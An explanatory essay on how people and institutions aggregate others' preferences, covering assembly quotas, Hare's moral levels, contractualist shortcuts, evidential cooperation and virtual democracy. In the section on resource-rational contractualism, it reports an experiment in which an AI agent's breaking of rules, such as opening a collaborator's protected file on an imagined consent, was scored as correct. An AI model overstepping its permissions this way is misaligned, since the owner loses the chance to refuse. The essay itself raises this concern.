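Flanigan and colleagues propose estimating each volunteer's probability of accepting an invitation and making the volunteer's chance of selection inversely proportional to it. If 6 per cent of graduates accept and 2 per cent of other people do, each volunteer without a degree gets three times the chance of a volunteer with one. Everyone in the population then has nearly the same chance of ending up on the panel. But the method can't represent people who would never accept, and it corrects only for characteristics that the organizers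 can observe.

Quotas can also treat individual volunteers unfairly. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found that in nine of ten real pools of volunteers, a widely used selection method gave some people almost no chance of a seat. Their method raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow. With this method, the person with the lowest chance in each pool had 26 to 65 per cent of the chance an equal lottery would have given them.

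Organizers could correct for opinions directly by adding a quota for them. The United Kingdom's climate assembly did this for attitudes to climate change, while the French organizers decided against it. Fabre and colleagues point out that figures on how many people hold each opinion are rarely as reliable as census data on age or education. These figures usually come from surveys, which some people also refuse to answer.

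## How do people weigh others' preferences with little time and thought?

People make most choices that affect others without a ballot, survey or assembly. A nurse deciding which patient to see first, for example, has seconds to weigh interests that nobody has measured. For such choices, people rely on trained habits and quick mental checks. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain what these shortcuts approximate and when they go wrong.

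### Hare's archangel and prole

The philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels, most fully in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. His earlier lecture *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978) introduced them through two imaginary extremes. One of these, the archangel, has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In any situation he instantly surveys the possible actions and their consequences, then looks for a prescription he could accept whichever person's place he occupied. Hare argued that only what is best overall for everyone affected can pass this test, so the archangel reaches the same verdicts as a utilitarian who weighs all preferences.

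The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't reason this way even when he has plenty of time. He follows simple principles, such as "keep your promises", that he learned from other people. Hare thought we all resemble both characters to some degree.

The archangel's thinking is supposed to select the prole's principles. The best set is the one whose acceptance leads people to act as nearly as possible as an archangel would. This may differ from the set that would do the most good if everyone followed it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes a principle's observance utility, the good that comes from carrying it out, from its acceptance utility, the good that comes from people trying to live by it.

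Suppose people are tempted to break a promise in 100 situations. Breaking it would do 10 units of good in ten of them and 10 units of harm in the other ninety. People who never break promises score zero. People who break them whenever they think this would do more good would gain 100 units if they always judged correctly. But if they misjudge one case in five, they break eight promises that they should break and eighteen that they should keep, for a net loss of 100 units. Judging case by case does more good than always keeping promises only if people misjudge fewer than one case in ten.

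Hare expected many misjudgments, because people under pressure "cook" their reasoning. Someone in trouble easily sees how much a lie would help him and overlooks its indirect harms. Hare therefore wanted principles that are simple enough to learn and backed by strong feelings. In one of his examples, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lies to the border guards about what it contains. He is certain that he ought to lie, yet he feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

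To choose between principles, we have to consider how often each kind of case occurs. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to always wear one, even after hearing a vivid story about a driver who survived because he was thrown clear. Since no one can reason as well as Hare's imagined archangel, Hare left the choice of principles to ordinary people thinking carefully, or to others they trust to do it.

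Sometimes two principles conflict. Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic when an old friend from Australia, who is in Oxford for only one afternoon, turns up hoping to see the colleges. The principles don't determine which of them should give way, so he has to think critically about this case. Hare gives no general formula for when to think critically, because that depends on how far each person can trust their own reasoning.

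### Objections to the two levels

Critics of utilitarianism often describe a sheriff who could prevent a lynching by having an innocent man hanged. Hare replied that a good upbringing makes us recoil from this, and that there are good utilitarian reasons for such an upbringing. Our intuitions suit common cases, so it is no surprise that the utilitarian answer in a bizarre case conflicts with them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepted this reply in his review of Hare's *Moral Thinking* for the London Review of Books. He agreed that it is better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to consider it case by case.

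Nagel doubted that usefulness explains our principles. When we refuse to betray a friend, our reason seems to be the friendship itself, and Hare has to treat this impression as a kind of illusion. Nagel also objected that Hare fitted everyday principles to people's natural partiality towards themselves and those close to them. Hare had written that he might hold much stricter principles if he were as saintly as Mother Teresa. According to Nagel, this allows people's selfishness to rule out stricter principles that would do more good if people accepted them. A utilitarian could answer that the calculation should also include the effort of getting people to accept a principle and the chance of failing.

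Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that one person can think at both of Hare's levels, the intuitive and the critical. A person who knows that her horror of lying is only a device for producing good results may feel it less when she is tempted to lie. Hare compared her to a commander who can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the principles of warfare during the same battle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this comparison is convincing for rules of thumb, which a commander drops when they stop being useful, but less convincing for Hare's principles, which have to keep their emotional force even when someone has good reason to break them.

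In *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, McDonough (1992) argues that simple principles conflict far more often than Hare supposed. If even deciding about a picnic requires critical thinking, people will need it constantly, and its conclusions will keep clashing with the convictions they were trained to hold. McDonough thinks that mature people instead weigh the particulars of a case without a formula. Hare had objected that nobody clearly explains how to do such weighing, so people can use it to defend whatever they already believe.

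This dispute is partly about how often principles conflict and how badly people calculate, which nobody has measured. Nagel raised a further problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. Even if we imagine ourselves in everyone's position, we can combine their preferences in more than one way, and the logic of moral language doesn't require us to add them up.

### Living every life in turn

One way to combine people's preferences is to imagine that all their lives are yours. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses a thought experiment in which you live every human life in order of birth, starting about 300,000 years ago, and ask what you would want people to do today. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed that a planner should choose as if she had an equal chance of being each person. In 1971, John Rawls proposed that she choose without knowing the chances.

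All three are aggregative principles. To apply one, you combine everyone's lives into a single imagined prospect and consider what a self-interested person would choose if she faced it. To decide what to build on the empty plot, for example, you would imagine living as Ruth, then as Tomas, then as Ines. You would then compare parts of one imagined future, which is more familiar than comparing three people's gains on an abstract scale, although you still have to know what a workshop is like for Ines.

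Living the lives in sequence gives exactly the same choices as the utilitarian sum under three conditions. The person who imagines the lives must always choose what gives her the most utility. Social welfare must be the sum of the utilities she assigns to the separate lives. And the utility of living one life after another must be the sum of their utilities:

v(A, then B) = v(A) + v(B)

If she shares the three neighbours' numbers, she then picks the workshop, which has the highest sum. Harsanyi's lottery ranks options by the average instead of the sum, which makes no difference when the number of people is fixed. In Rawls's version, if she values an unknown prospect by its worst possibility, she picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off. Here that is the garden, where nobody gets less than 4.

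Real people don't satisfy the last condition precisely, so the match with the utilitarian sum is only approximate. Many prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even if both contain the same experiences. Reading *Moby Dick* is worth less to most people the second time. People also care less about what happens later. If the planner discounts her future by 1 per cent a year, a life that begins a hundred years later in the sequence counts for only 37 per cent as much, merely because of its place in the order.

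Basing the principle on what a person would choose has one advantage for a planner with limited intelligence. Suppose everyone benefits greatly if she writes a correct proof of a very hard theorem, benefits slightly if she leaves the page blank, and suffers if she writes a faulty proof. Maximizing welfare would require her to write the correct proof if one exists, even though she has no realistic way of finding it. A self-interested person would leave the page blank, so under the aggregative principle the planner should too. But the principle also reproduces human mistakes, such as circular preferences. Correcting those mistakes means replacing the real person with an idealized one, whose choices may be harder to predict or to trust.

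### Approximating an agreement

According to contractualism, people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions, so shortcuts should approximate that agreement. Reaching a real agreement is slow, and often the people affected can't meet. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think people already choose among approximations that take less time and thought, and in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* they propose that AI systems do the same. They call this resource-rational contractualism.

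Levine and colleagues arrange the methods in a grid, with columns for how much of the negotiation takes place and rows for what the parties negotiate about.

| | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A single case** | Meeting of those affected | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| **Weights for others' welfare** | Health bodies setting priorities | Implied valuation | Fixed weights |
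| **Rules** | Legislature | Universalization | Following a rule |

The top left corner is the most accurate and costs the most effort. The bottom right corner is the cheapest and the least accurate.

Virtual bargaining means working out what the people affected would agree to if they could talk. You list these people and the possible actions, including ones nobody has suggested yet, and imagine what each person would accept if fully informed. Suppose a stranger offers Hank more than a million dollars to stick a few plastic forks in his neighbour's lawn, and Hank can't ask the neighbour. The usual rule forbids interfering with other people's property without permission, but the neighbour would almost certainly agree in return for a share of the money. If the stranger offered less than 20 dollars for breaking all the neighbour's windows, the neighbour would refuse.

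One quick way to weigh others' preferences is universalization, which means considering what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Imagine twenty households that share a well. An extra barrel a day is worth 1 unit to a household, but if they draw more than five extra barrels in total, the well runs dry and every household loses 10. One household could take an extra barrel without harming anyone. But if all twenty want one, permitting it would leave each household 9 units worse off, so none should take one. If only three want one, permitting it does no harm. This check takes much less work than modelling twenty negotiators, but it assumes that everyone will follow the same policy. The result can also depend on how the policy is described. When all twenty households want an extra barrel, "anyone may take an extra barrel" fails the test, but "anyone with a newborn baby may take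 an extra barrel" might pass.

If you give each person's welfare a fixed weight, you can decide whether to do a favour with a little arithmetic. Suppose you count your brother's welfare at 0.6 of your own and a stranger's at 0.2. A favour that lowers your welfare by 3 units and raises the other person's by 10 is then worth doing for your brother (6 against 3) but not for the stranger (2 against 3). With equal weights for everybody, this becomes the utilitarian sum. In implied valuation, you imagine what weight the affected person would infer from your choice. If you won't give up 1 unit to spare a friend a loss of 10, she can conclude that you count her welfare at less than a tenth of your own.

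Following a rule or a precedent takes almost no thought, because somebody has already weighed the preferences involved. It works as long as the new case resembles those the rule was made for. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, all the affected neighbours have been invited to a party and have agreed that it can go on late. Someone who knows only the rule would stop the party, but someone who sees the rule as a stand-in for what neighbours would normally agree to can make an exception, because these neighbours have actually agreed.

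### Do people prefer the sum or the Nash product?

The shortcuts can't all approximate the same ideal if utilitarians want the largest sum of utilities and contractualists want terms that everyone would accept. Economists often represent the contractualist ideal with the Nash product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether the sum or the Nash product better matches people's judgments in *Intuitions of Compromise*.

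Researchers told adults in the United States that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal affected three equally large groups, for instance by cutting the cost of a medical visit or the wait for an appointment. Participants chose the "best compromise". In a typical case, one proposal saved two groups 101 dollars per visit and the third group 1 dollar, another saved every group 51 dollars, and the last was worse than both overall. The first proposal has the largest sum of savings across the three groups (203, against 153 for the second), but the second has the largest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the first).

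Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers in cases where the two rules disagreed and 132 where they agreed. Random guessing would pick any given proposal a third of the time.

| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the option both rules favour, when they agreed |
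|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People clearly preferred the proposal with the highest Nash product, even when they saw the chart designed to represent the sum. Without charts they were much less consistent, and 29 per cent chose the proposal that maximised neither the product nor the sum.

These cases don't show why people chose as they did. The outcomes were always 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules can strictly disagree only when one proposal gives the groups 101, 101 and 1, which has the larger sum, and the other gives every group 51, which has the larger product. A preference for equal shares, or concern for the worst-off group, would also favour 51 for everyone. Asking for a "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gave every group something.

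Moore and colleagues have some evidence against these simpler explanations. In a further study without charts, the outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101, so exactly equal shares were rare, and people still favoured the Nash product. They also preferred it to a rule based only on the worst-off group's outcome, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. Earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and others found that people prefer the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off. Together these results suggest many people want a rule between the two, such as the Nash product. Moore and colleagues doubt that anyone multiplies the numbers in their head, and leave open what mental shortcut produces these answers.

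The choice between the two rules may also matter less often than the debate suggests. The rules disagreed in 17 per cent of Moore and colleagues' randomly generated cases. In three existing data sets used in AI research, including one of dilemmas for self-driving cars, they disagreed in about 1.5 per cent of cases or fewer.

### Choosing which shortcut to use

Someone with several methods available also has to decide how much thought a case deserves. Levine and colleagues propose choosing the method m that maximizes

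E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)]

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, each Δu is one person's gain over having no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method, including computing and asking people questions. E is an average over what the agent doesn't know, so the agent maximizes the expected Nash product minus the cost.

Suppose following a rule leads to an expected product of 80, and simulating a bargain leads to 95. Measured in the same units, the time and thought required are 1 for the rule and 10 for the bargain. Subtracting these leaves 79 for the rule and 85 for the bargain, so the agent should simulate the bargain. If the stakes are lower, so that both products are ten times smaller but the time and thought required stay the same, the rule is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and the bargain is worth 9.5 − 10 = −0.5. The agent should then follow the rule, although the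 bargain would still produce the better arrangement.

However, subtracting a penalty for effort from a Nash product makes the agent's choice depend again on the units in which people report their utilities. If one person in the first case used units ten times as large, the products would fall to 8 and 9.5, and the agent would switch to the rule, although nobody's preferences or stakes had changed. Using the logarithm of the product would remove this dependence, but then the stakes would no longer affect the choice, because dividing everyone's gains by ten would lower both logarithms equally. An agent that should think harder when more is at stake therefore needs a common scale for people's gains and its own effort.

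The agent also has to estimate how good each method's result will be before using it. In their experiment, Levine and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple test. The agent should follow a rule if the case is ordinary or the stakes are low, and simulate a bargain if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate.

### A test with language models

The experiment used four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Each model judged 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule. For example, an agent might need a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule did minor harm and benefited everyone involved. In the 120 easy cases, it did more harm and brought a smaller benefit to the rule-breaker alone.

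Levine and colleagues prompted the models in four ways. They asked for only a yes or no, told the model to find and apply the obvious rules, told it to simulate a bargain, or told it to choose between applying rules and simulating a bargain. They measured effort by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the output.

| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
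|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | High | Fairly high | Few |
| Follow rules | High | Low | Few |
| Simulate a bargain | High | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose a method | High | Between rules and bargaining | Between rules and bargaining |

When models could choose a method, they mostly followed rules in easy cases and more often simulated a bargain in hard ones. The smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit most from the prompt that offered this choice. The prompt that asked only for a yes or no also did reasonably well with very little computation, so instructions on how to reason may not be worth adding for stronger models.

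"Accuracy" here means agreement with answers that Levine and colleagues wrote. Their standard was mutual benefit, so they counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case and wrong in every easy one. In the bargaining prompt, they told the models to maximize mutual benefit and set aside other moral ideas, so the prompt's high score shows mainly that the models could follow that instruction. A utilitarian who compared total benefit with total harm would probably have given the same answers. The experiment shows that prompts can make a model spend more effort on cases where a simple rule fails, but it can't show that simulated bargaining is the right way to handle them.

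The experiment also did not compare the simulated bargains with real ones. Its stories made fairly clear what each person stood to gain or lose. But an agent that opens a colleague's protected file because it imagines she would agree may be wrong about her, and she has had no chance to refuse.

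## How can agents serve a compromise with others they cannot contact?

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) considers agents who can never contact each other. The universe may contain many civilizations that are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. If some of their inhabitants care about what happens everywhere, including places they will never see, an agent here can promote the values of an agent there, and vice versa. But neither can ask what the other wants, propose a deal, check that the other kept to it, or find out whether it guessed the other's wishes wrongly.

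### What both sides could gain

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example that we can place in two such regions. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of utility for each unit of resources that either of them spends on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so x units spent on them in one region give him √(2x) units of utility. If both spend everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11.3 and he gets about 3.85. Both gain because the first units spent on Bob's values in Alice's region give him much more utility than the last units he would have spent in his own.

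This split has the highest Nash product, with the selfish outcome as the fallback. Alice and Bob would also reach it if each maximized the same compromise utility function:

Alice's utility + 1.92 × Bob's utility

Each can do this alone, because what Bob does in his region doesn't change the value of what Alice does in hers. (This would fail for someone who wants, say, at least one copy of a book to survive somewhere, since a second copy adds nothing.)

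The agents must all use the same weights. Suppose each favors their own values, so that Alice spends only 1 unit on Bob's values and Bob spends 3 on them. Alice gets 11 and Bob about 3.86. If they had spent 2 units each, Alice would still have 11, and Bob would have 4. Treutlein proves that, under fairly general conditions, agents who maximize different weighted sums miss gains of this kind.

### Why either of them would cooperate

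Bob would do even better if Alice spent 1.85 units on his values while he spent nothing on hers, and she would never know. To explain why Bob might cooperate anyway, Oesterheld uses a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to the others. A person who answers C gives each of the other 19 people 2 dollars, and a person who answers D gets 5 dollars. Whatever the others do, each person gets 5 dollars more by answering D. But everyone gets 38 dollars if all answer C, and only 5 if all answer D.

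Now suppose the participants learn from the letter that all twenty of them reason in very similar ways. Someone who chooses C then has evidence that the others will choose C too. Her expected payoff is higher with C if her choice raises each other participant's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

Decision theorists dispute whether this is a good reason to cooperate. It is under evidential decision theory, where an action is judged by what one should expect to happen given that one takes it, but not under causal decision theory, because nobody's letter affects anybody else's. The proposal also assumes that there are distant agents who reason as we do but want different things. Lukas Gloor calls this "far from a trivial assumption" in his introduction to multiverse-wide cooperation via superrationality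 (MSR), the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*. The rest of the proposal depends on both this assumption and the disputed reason for cooperating.

If the reasoning works, an agent can help whichever values it is best placed to help, even if the agents who hold those values can't help it in return. In another of Oesterheld's games, each of six people in a circle can either keep 2 dollars or give 5 to the next person. If they reason alike and all give, everyone gets 5 dollars, although nobody can repay the person who gave to them.

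### Simple rules in place of the full function

Alice and Bob knew each other's utility functions and resources. A real agent would need to know which value systems exist among distant cooperators, how common each is, and what everyone can do about them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor calls consulting a compromise utility function for every decision "much too noisy and effortful". He instead proposes cooperation heuristics, simple rules that approximate the function well enough to be useful.

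The easiest rule is to give other value systems large benefits when this requires only a small sacrifice. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She could reduce it by one more unit or help build a flourishing society worth 100 units to agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover whose world has plenty of art and a lot of suffering faces the opposite choice. If both help, each does far better by their own values than if neither does.

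A companion rule is to avoid harming other values for a small gain. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* quotes a proposal by Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control divert equal amounts from their budgets to a cause both sides support. Charities rarely do this, perhaps because each side overrates its own effectiveness, or because one side is more effective and would lose from an equal cut. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) argues that superrational agents have a reason to withdraw from such contests even without a deal. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is the newer name for superrational cooperation.) A supporter of one side who gives to the common cause has evidence that distant supporters of the other side will do the same.

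Agents can also concentrate on shared priorities, which are projects that are good by their own values and by many other value systems. Gloor considers this relatively safe. An agent who works on a shared priority achieves something it wants even if the whole theory is wrong.

Following comparative advantage can produce larger gains but is riskier. Agents do whatever they are unusually well placed to do for any of the value systems, even if it does nothing for their own. People cannot compare their skills with those of unknown agents in other regions, so Gloor suggests they compare themselves with other people on Earth.

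### What crude rules miss

Heuristics save effort but lose accuracy, and the loss falls mostly on values that are rare or hard to benefit. Suppose ten value systems are equally common. An agent who works on a popular project gives one unit to each of eight of them and nothing to the other two. One agent in twenty has an unusual chance to give 20 units to one of those two instead. If everyone simply does what most value systems favour, the eight get 1 unit each per agent and the two get nothing, for a total of 8. If everyone first checks for unusual chances, the eight average 0.95 units each per agent and the two average 0.5, for a total of 8.6. But if checking takes a tenth of everyone's working time, that total falls to 7.74. Skipping the check then produces more overall, but it gives supporters of the two neglected value systems no reason to take part.

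One way to protect such values is to adjust the weights in the compromise function. Variance normalization divides each value system's scores by their standard deviation, so that all the value systems have the same spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how widely scores are spread around their average. In this example, X's scores for the three possible actions have a standard deviation of about 41.1, and Y's have a standard deviation of about 0.82.

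| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Raw sum | **100** | 62 | 1 |
| X, normalized | 2.43 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Y, normalized | 0 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Normalized sum | 2.43 | **3.91** | 1.22 |

The first action has the highest raw sum because X's numbers are so much larger that Y's barely affect the total. The second action, which is Y's favourite and still fairly good for X, has the highest normalized sum. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this normalization is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say".

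Gloor values the method because it makes rare opportunities count for more. Suppose one action in ten gives value system R 100 units and the rest give it nothing, while half of all actions give value system S one unit. The standard deviations are 30 and 0.5, and dividing by them makes R's rare gain count as 3.3 and S's common gain as 2. An agent who must choose between them should help R. If both sets of scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two gains would count equally.

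But the weights depend on which actions we include. Suppose we add a fourth action, which X scores at −20 and Y at 100. The normalized sum now picks the first action instead of the second, although X and Y still give the original three the same scores. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, reports that every normalization has this defect unless it wastes possible gains or lets one party dictate the result. The post says that their search for a principled way to normalize each utility function separately failed "in a certain sense". The defect is especially a problem for agents who can't communicate, since they may consider different lists of actions and so get different weights.

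Normalization can also leave a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. In an example from Treutlein, two agents both score 0 if each follows its own values. The first has an alternative that lowers its own score by 1 and raises the second's by 3, while the second's only alternative harms both. Their scores have the same spread, so normalization changes nothing, and maximizing the sum requires the first agent to accept the loss. No arrangement benefits both, so the first agent should refuse to take part.

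Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome directly, using the Nash product, and work out the weights afterwards, as we did for Alice and Bob. This way, nobody ends up worse off than under the fallback. However, a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

### Choosing a rule that secretly favours oneself

Agents can also go wrong by following a different rule from the one they think they are following, a mistake Gloor calls superrationalizing. He illustrates it with two invented groups: the Straightforwardists, whose priorities most value systems share, and the Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual and hard to serve.

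The Straightforwardists settle for a crude rule, such as supporting whatever most value systems favour, because it happens to serve them well. The Complicatedists don't have that reason, so the Straightforwardists' choice is no evidence that the Complicatedists will choose the same rule. The Complicatedists make the opposite mistake if they take extreme care to protect rare values only because their own are rare.

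The Complicatedists can also be too trusting. They might put all their effort into the popular project and expect others to look out for unusual chances to help them. But if even they don't look for unusual chances to help other rare values, they have little reason to think anyone else does.

Oesterheld suggests asking whether people with other values would plausibly reach the same decision. This test depends on honest answers, and people are good at finding impartial reasons for what suits them. Committing to a random choice, such as working on an unfamiliar cause if a die shows six, makes self-serving decisions harder, but only for people who would follow through on a six instead of rolling again.

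### Trade in theory and in practice

According to Gloor, an ideal reasoner would form a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, set the weights so that everyone gains equally, or perhaps in proportion to their power, if all adopt it, and then maximize the sum. Setting the weights is by far the hardest part. The reasoner has to predict what every agent would do in every situation under some trial weights, including their mistakes, add up what each value system gains, adjust the weights, and repeat. Gloor tells readers not to attempt even an approximation.

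His practical version starts with value systems that have supporters on Earth. An agent weights them by how many of their supporters take the idea seriously and how influential those supporters are, then corrects for historical accidents that made some views more popular. It finds out what each group most wants, ideally by asking them, and uses a random draw to decide when to study the less familiar ones. It changes or drops projects that would harm other groups, and gives extra weight to the groups that lose most from these changes. It then works mainly on whatever it can do best compared with other cooperators. It might also set aside time each month for thinking about how to help one value system drawn at random.

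Leaving out unknown alien values does less harm than it seems to. Each additional value system takes some of everyone's attention, so a wider compromise doesn't necessarily benefit each participant more, and people are better at helping values they understand. Gloor also hopes that honest mistakes will favour each value system about as often as they neglect it. But mistakes that cancel out on average still waste effort, and he admits that the procedure might produce no gains.

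### How large the gains might be

Later work suggests that the gains may often be small. In one of Treutlein's models, agents hold one of two value systems, and value grows with the square root of resources. If an agent thinks half of the others hold the other value system, the best symmetric compromise raises its expected utility by 41 per cent. If it thinks a quarter of them do, the gain is about 5 per cent. At a tenth, the gain is 0.6 per cent, which is less than the agent would lose by spending one hour of a forty-hour week on deliberation. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when value grows with the logarithm of resources.

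The gains also depend on whose choices ours give evidence about. If our decision to cooperate is mostly evidence about distant agents who share our values, it gives us little reason to expect help from anyone else. Finnveden guesses, without any measurement, that our choices are at least a tenth as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share ours. He infers that we should care at least a tenth as much about the values of people who differ from us as about our own. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject states that the organization does not currently prioritize research on it.

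### Leaving the details to more capable successors

These difficulties are a reason to do little of the detailed work now. Finnveden expects future agents to know far more about which other value systems exist, and to face direct decisions about how to use distant resources. Oesterheld recommends making sure that advanced AI systems reason well about decision theory, so that they can work out the compromise themselves. If people instead built their own attempt at a compromise function into an AI, they would build in their mistakes too. An AI that worked out the compromise itself could correct such mistakes, and could stop compromising if it found that no distant cooperators exist.

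Its original values would still matter, because they help determine the compromise. If a thousand equally powerful civilizations each build such an AI, each civilization's values have a thousandth of the influence over each of the thousand AIs, which adds up to as much influence as full control over one.

Waiting may also make it harder for agents to agree, because they will know more. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cakes. A strawberry cake is worth 2 units to one agent and 1 to the other, and these values are reversed for a vanilla cake. Each agent can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If both flavours are equally likely and each agent keeps its own cake, each expects 1.5 units. If they agree in advance to send everything to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth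 4.4 units, so each expects 2.2 units. But once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the agent who prefers strawberry gets nothing by keeping to the agreement and 1 unit by leaving it.

Oesterheld proposes that agents commit before they learn which side they will be on. Gloor doubts that people could keep such a commitment after losing. He also thinks most people already have a rough idea of whether their values would come out ahead, so those who expect to win can't assume everyone else will commit too.

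## Can predictions of people's preferences replace asking them?

Distant civilizations have to predict each other's preferences because they can't ask, while a charity or city might do so because it faces too many decisions to ask people every time. The charity or city could question each person once, build a model that predicts their preferences, and count the model's predictions as that person's votes on later decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee et al., 2020) calls this virtual democracy.

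### Four stages from comparisons to a decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built an early four-stage version for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one group of people or another.

The first stage collects comparisons, in this case from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to choose between two such accidents. About 1.3 million people made 18 million choices, or roughly 14 each. The data describe each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many girls, male executives or dogs would die.

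The second stage learns a model of each voter. The model gives every number on the list a weight, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted total. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(u(x) − u(z))

where Φ is a standard curve that turns a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 84 per cent and 3 gives 99.9 per cent. The computer looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

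The third stage summarizes the models by averaging their weights, because a car with a split second to react doesn't have time to evaluate 1.3 million models. In the fourth stage, the car uses the average weights to calculate the utility of each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest utility. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this outcome would be a winner under every voting rule that treats options alike and in which moving up a ballot never hurts an option's chances.

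That theorem applies only after the summary has replaced the voters, and the summary can rank options differently from the majority. Suppose 60 voters prefer x to z by 1 unit, and 40 prefer z to x by 3. x would win a majority vote, but the average preference for x over z is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the summary ranks z higher. Each of the 40 counts for more because they would answer more consistently, and the model uses consistency as a measure of how strong a preference is.

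In simulations with invented voters, the learned models produced the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92 per cent after 100. For the real data, Noothigattu and colleagues could test only the summary, which agreed with a Borda count of the individual models' predictions in 98 per cent of cases with two options and 95 per cent with ten. This test can't show whether the models were right about the 1.3 million people, because nobody knows what they would have chosen together.

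### Food donations in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to distributing surplus food. On a busy day, each dispatcher at the non-profit 412 Food Rescue has to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organizations got 70 per cent of the donations.

Twenty-three staff members, donors, volunteers and representatives of recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate and other features. A computer learned a model from each person's answers, and many participants also wrote their own scoring rule. Fifteen of them then saw both the learned model and their own rule, including cases where the two disagreed, and chose which should represent them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

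On 50 new comparisons per person, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average, against 78 per cent for the handwritten rules. The models' accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for one food pantry employee to 56 per cent for one volunteer, barely better than chance. The rule that volunteer wrote predicted 80 per cent of the same person's answers.

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count produces a list of twelve for a human dispatcher to choose from. The participants set the weights, on average giving the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. *WeBuildAI* reports a test on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, was 42 with the algorithm's choices and 68 with the dispatchers'. The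 median trip was 5.5 miles with the algorithm's choices and 6.15 with the dispatchers'.

The Borda count suits this purpose because it withstands prediction errors well. Suppose 60 voters rank A just above B, and 40 rank B ten places above A. Models might order neighbouring options correctly 60 per cent of the time and options ten places apart 95 per cent of the time. The predicted vote is then about 38 for A and 62 for B, so the majority changes from A to B. Under the Borda count, B beats A with either the true or the predicted rankings, because close calls, which models most often get wrong, have little effect on the scores. Kahng and colleagues proved that if one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. They also proved that this does not hold for the Kemeny rule, Copeland's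 method and other rules that follow pairwise majorities. The proof assumes that each model's errors are independent of the others'.

### Language models as stand-ins

The food-donation models can rank only recipients described by a fixed set of features. A language model can answer almost any question, so a model given a single interview with a person could in principle answer for them on many topics.

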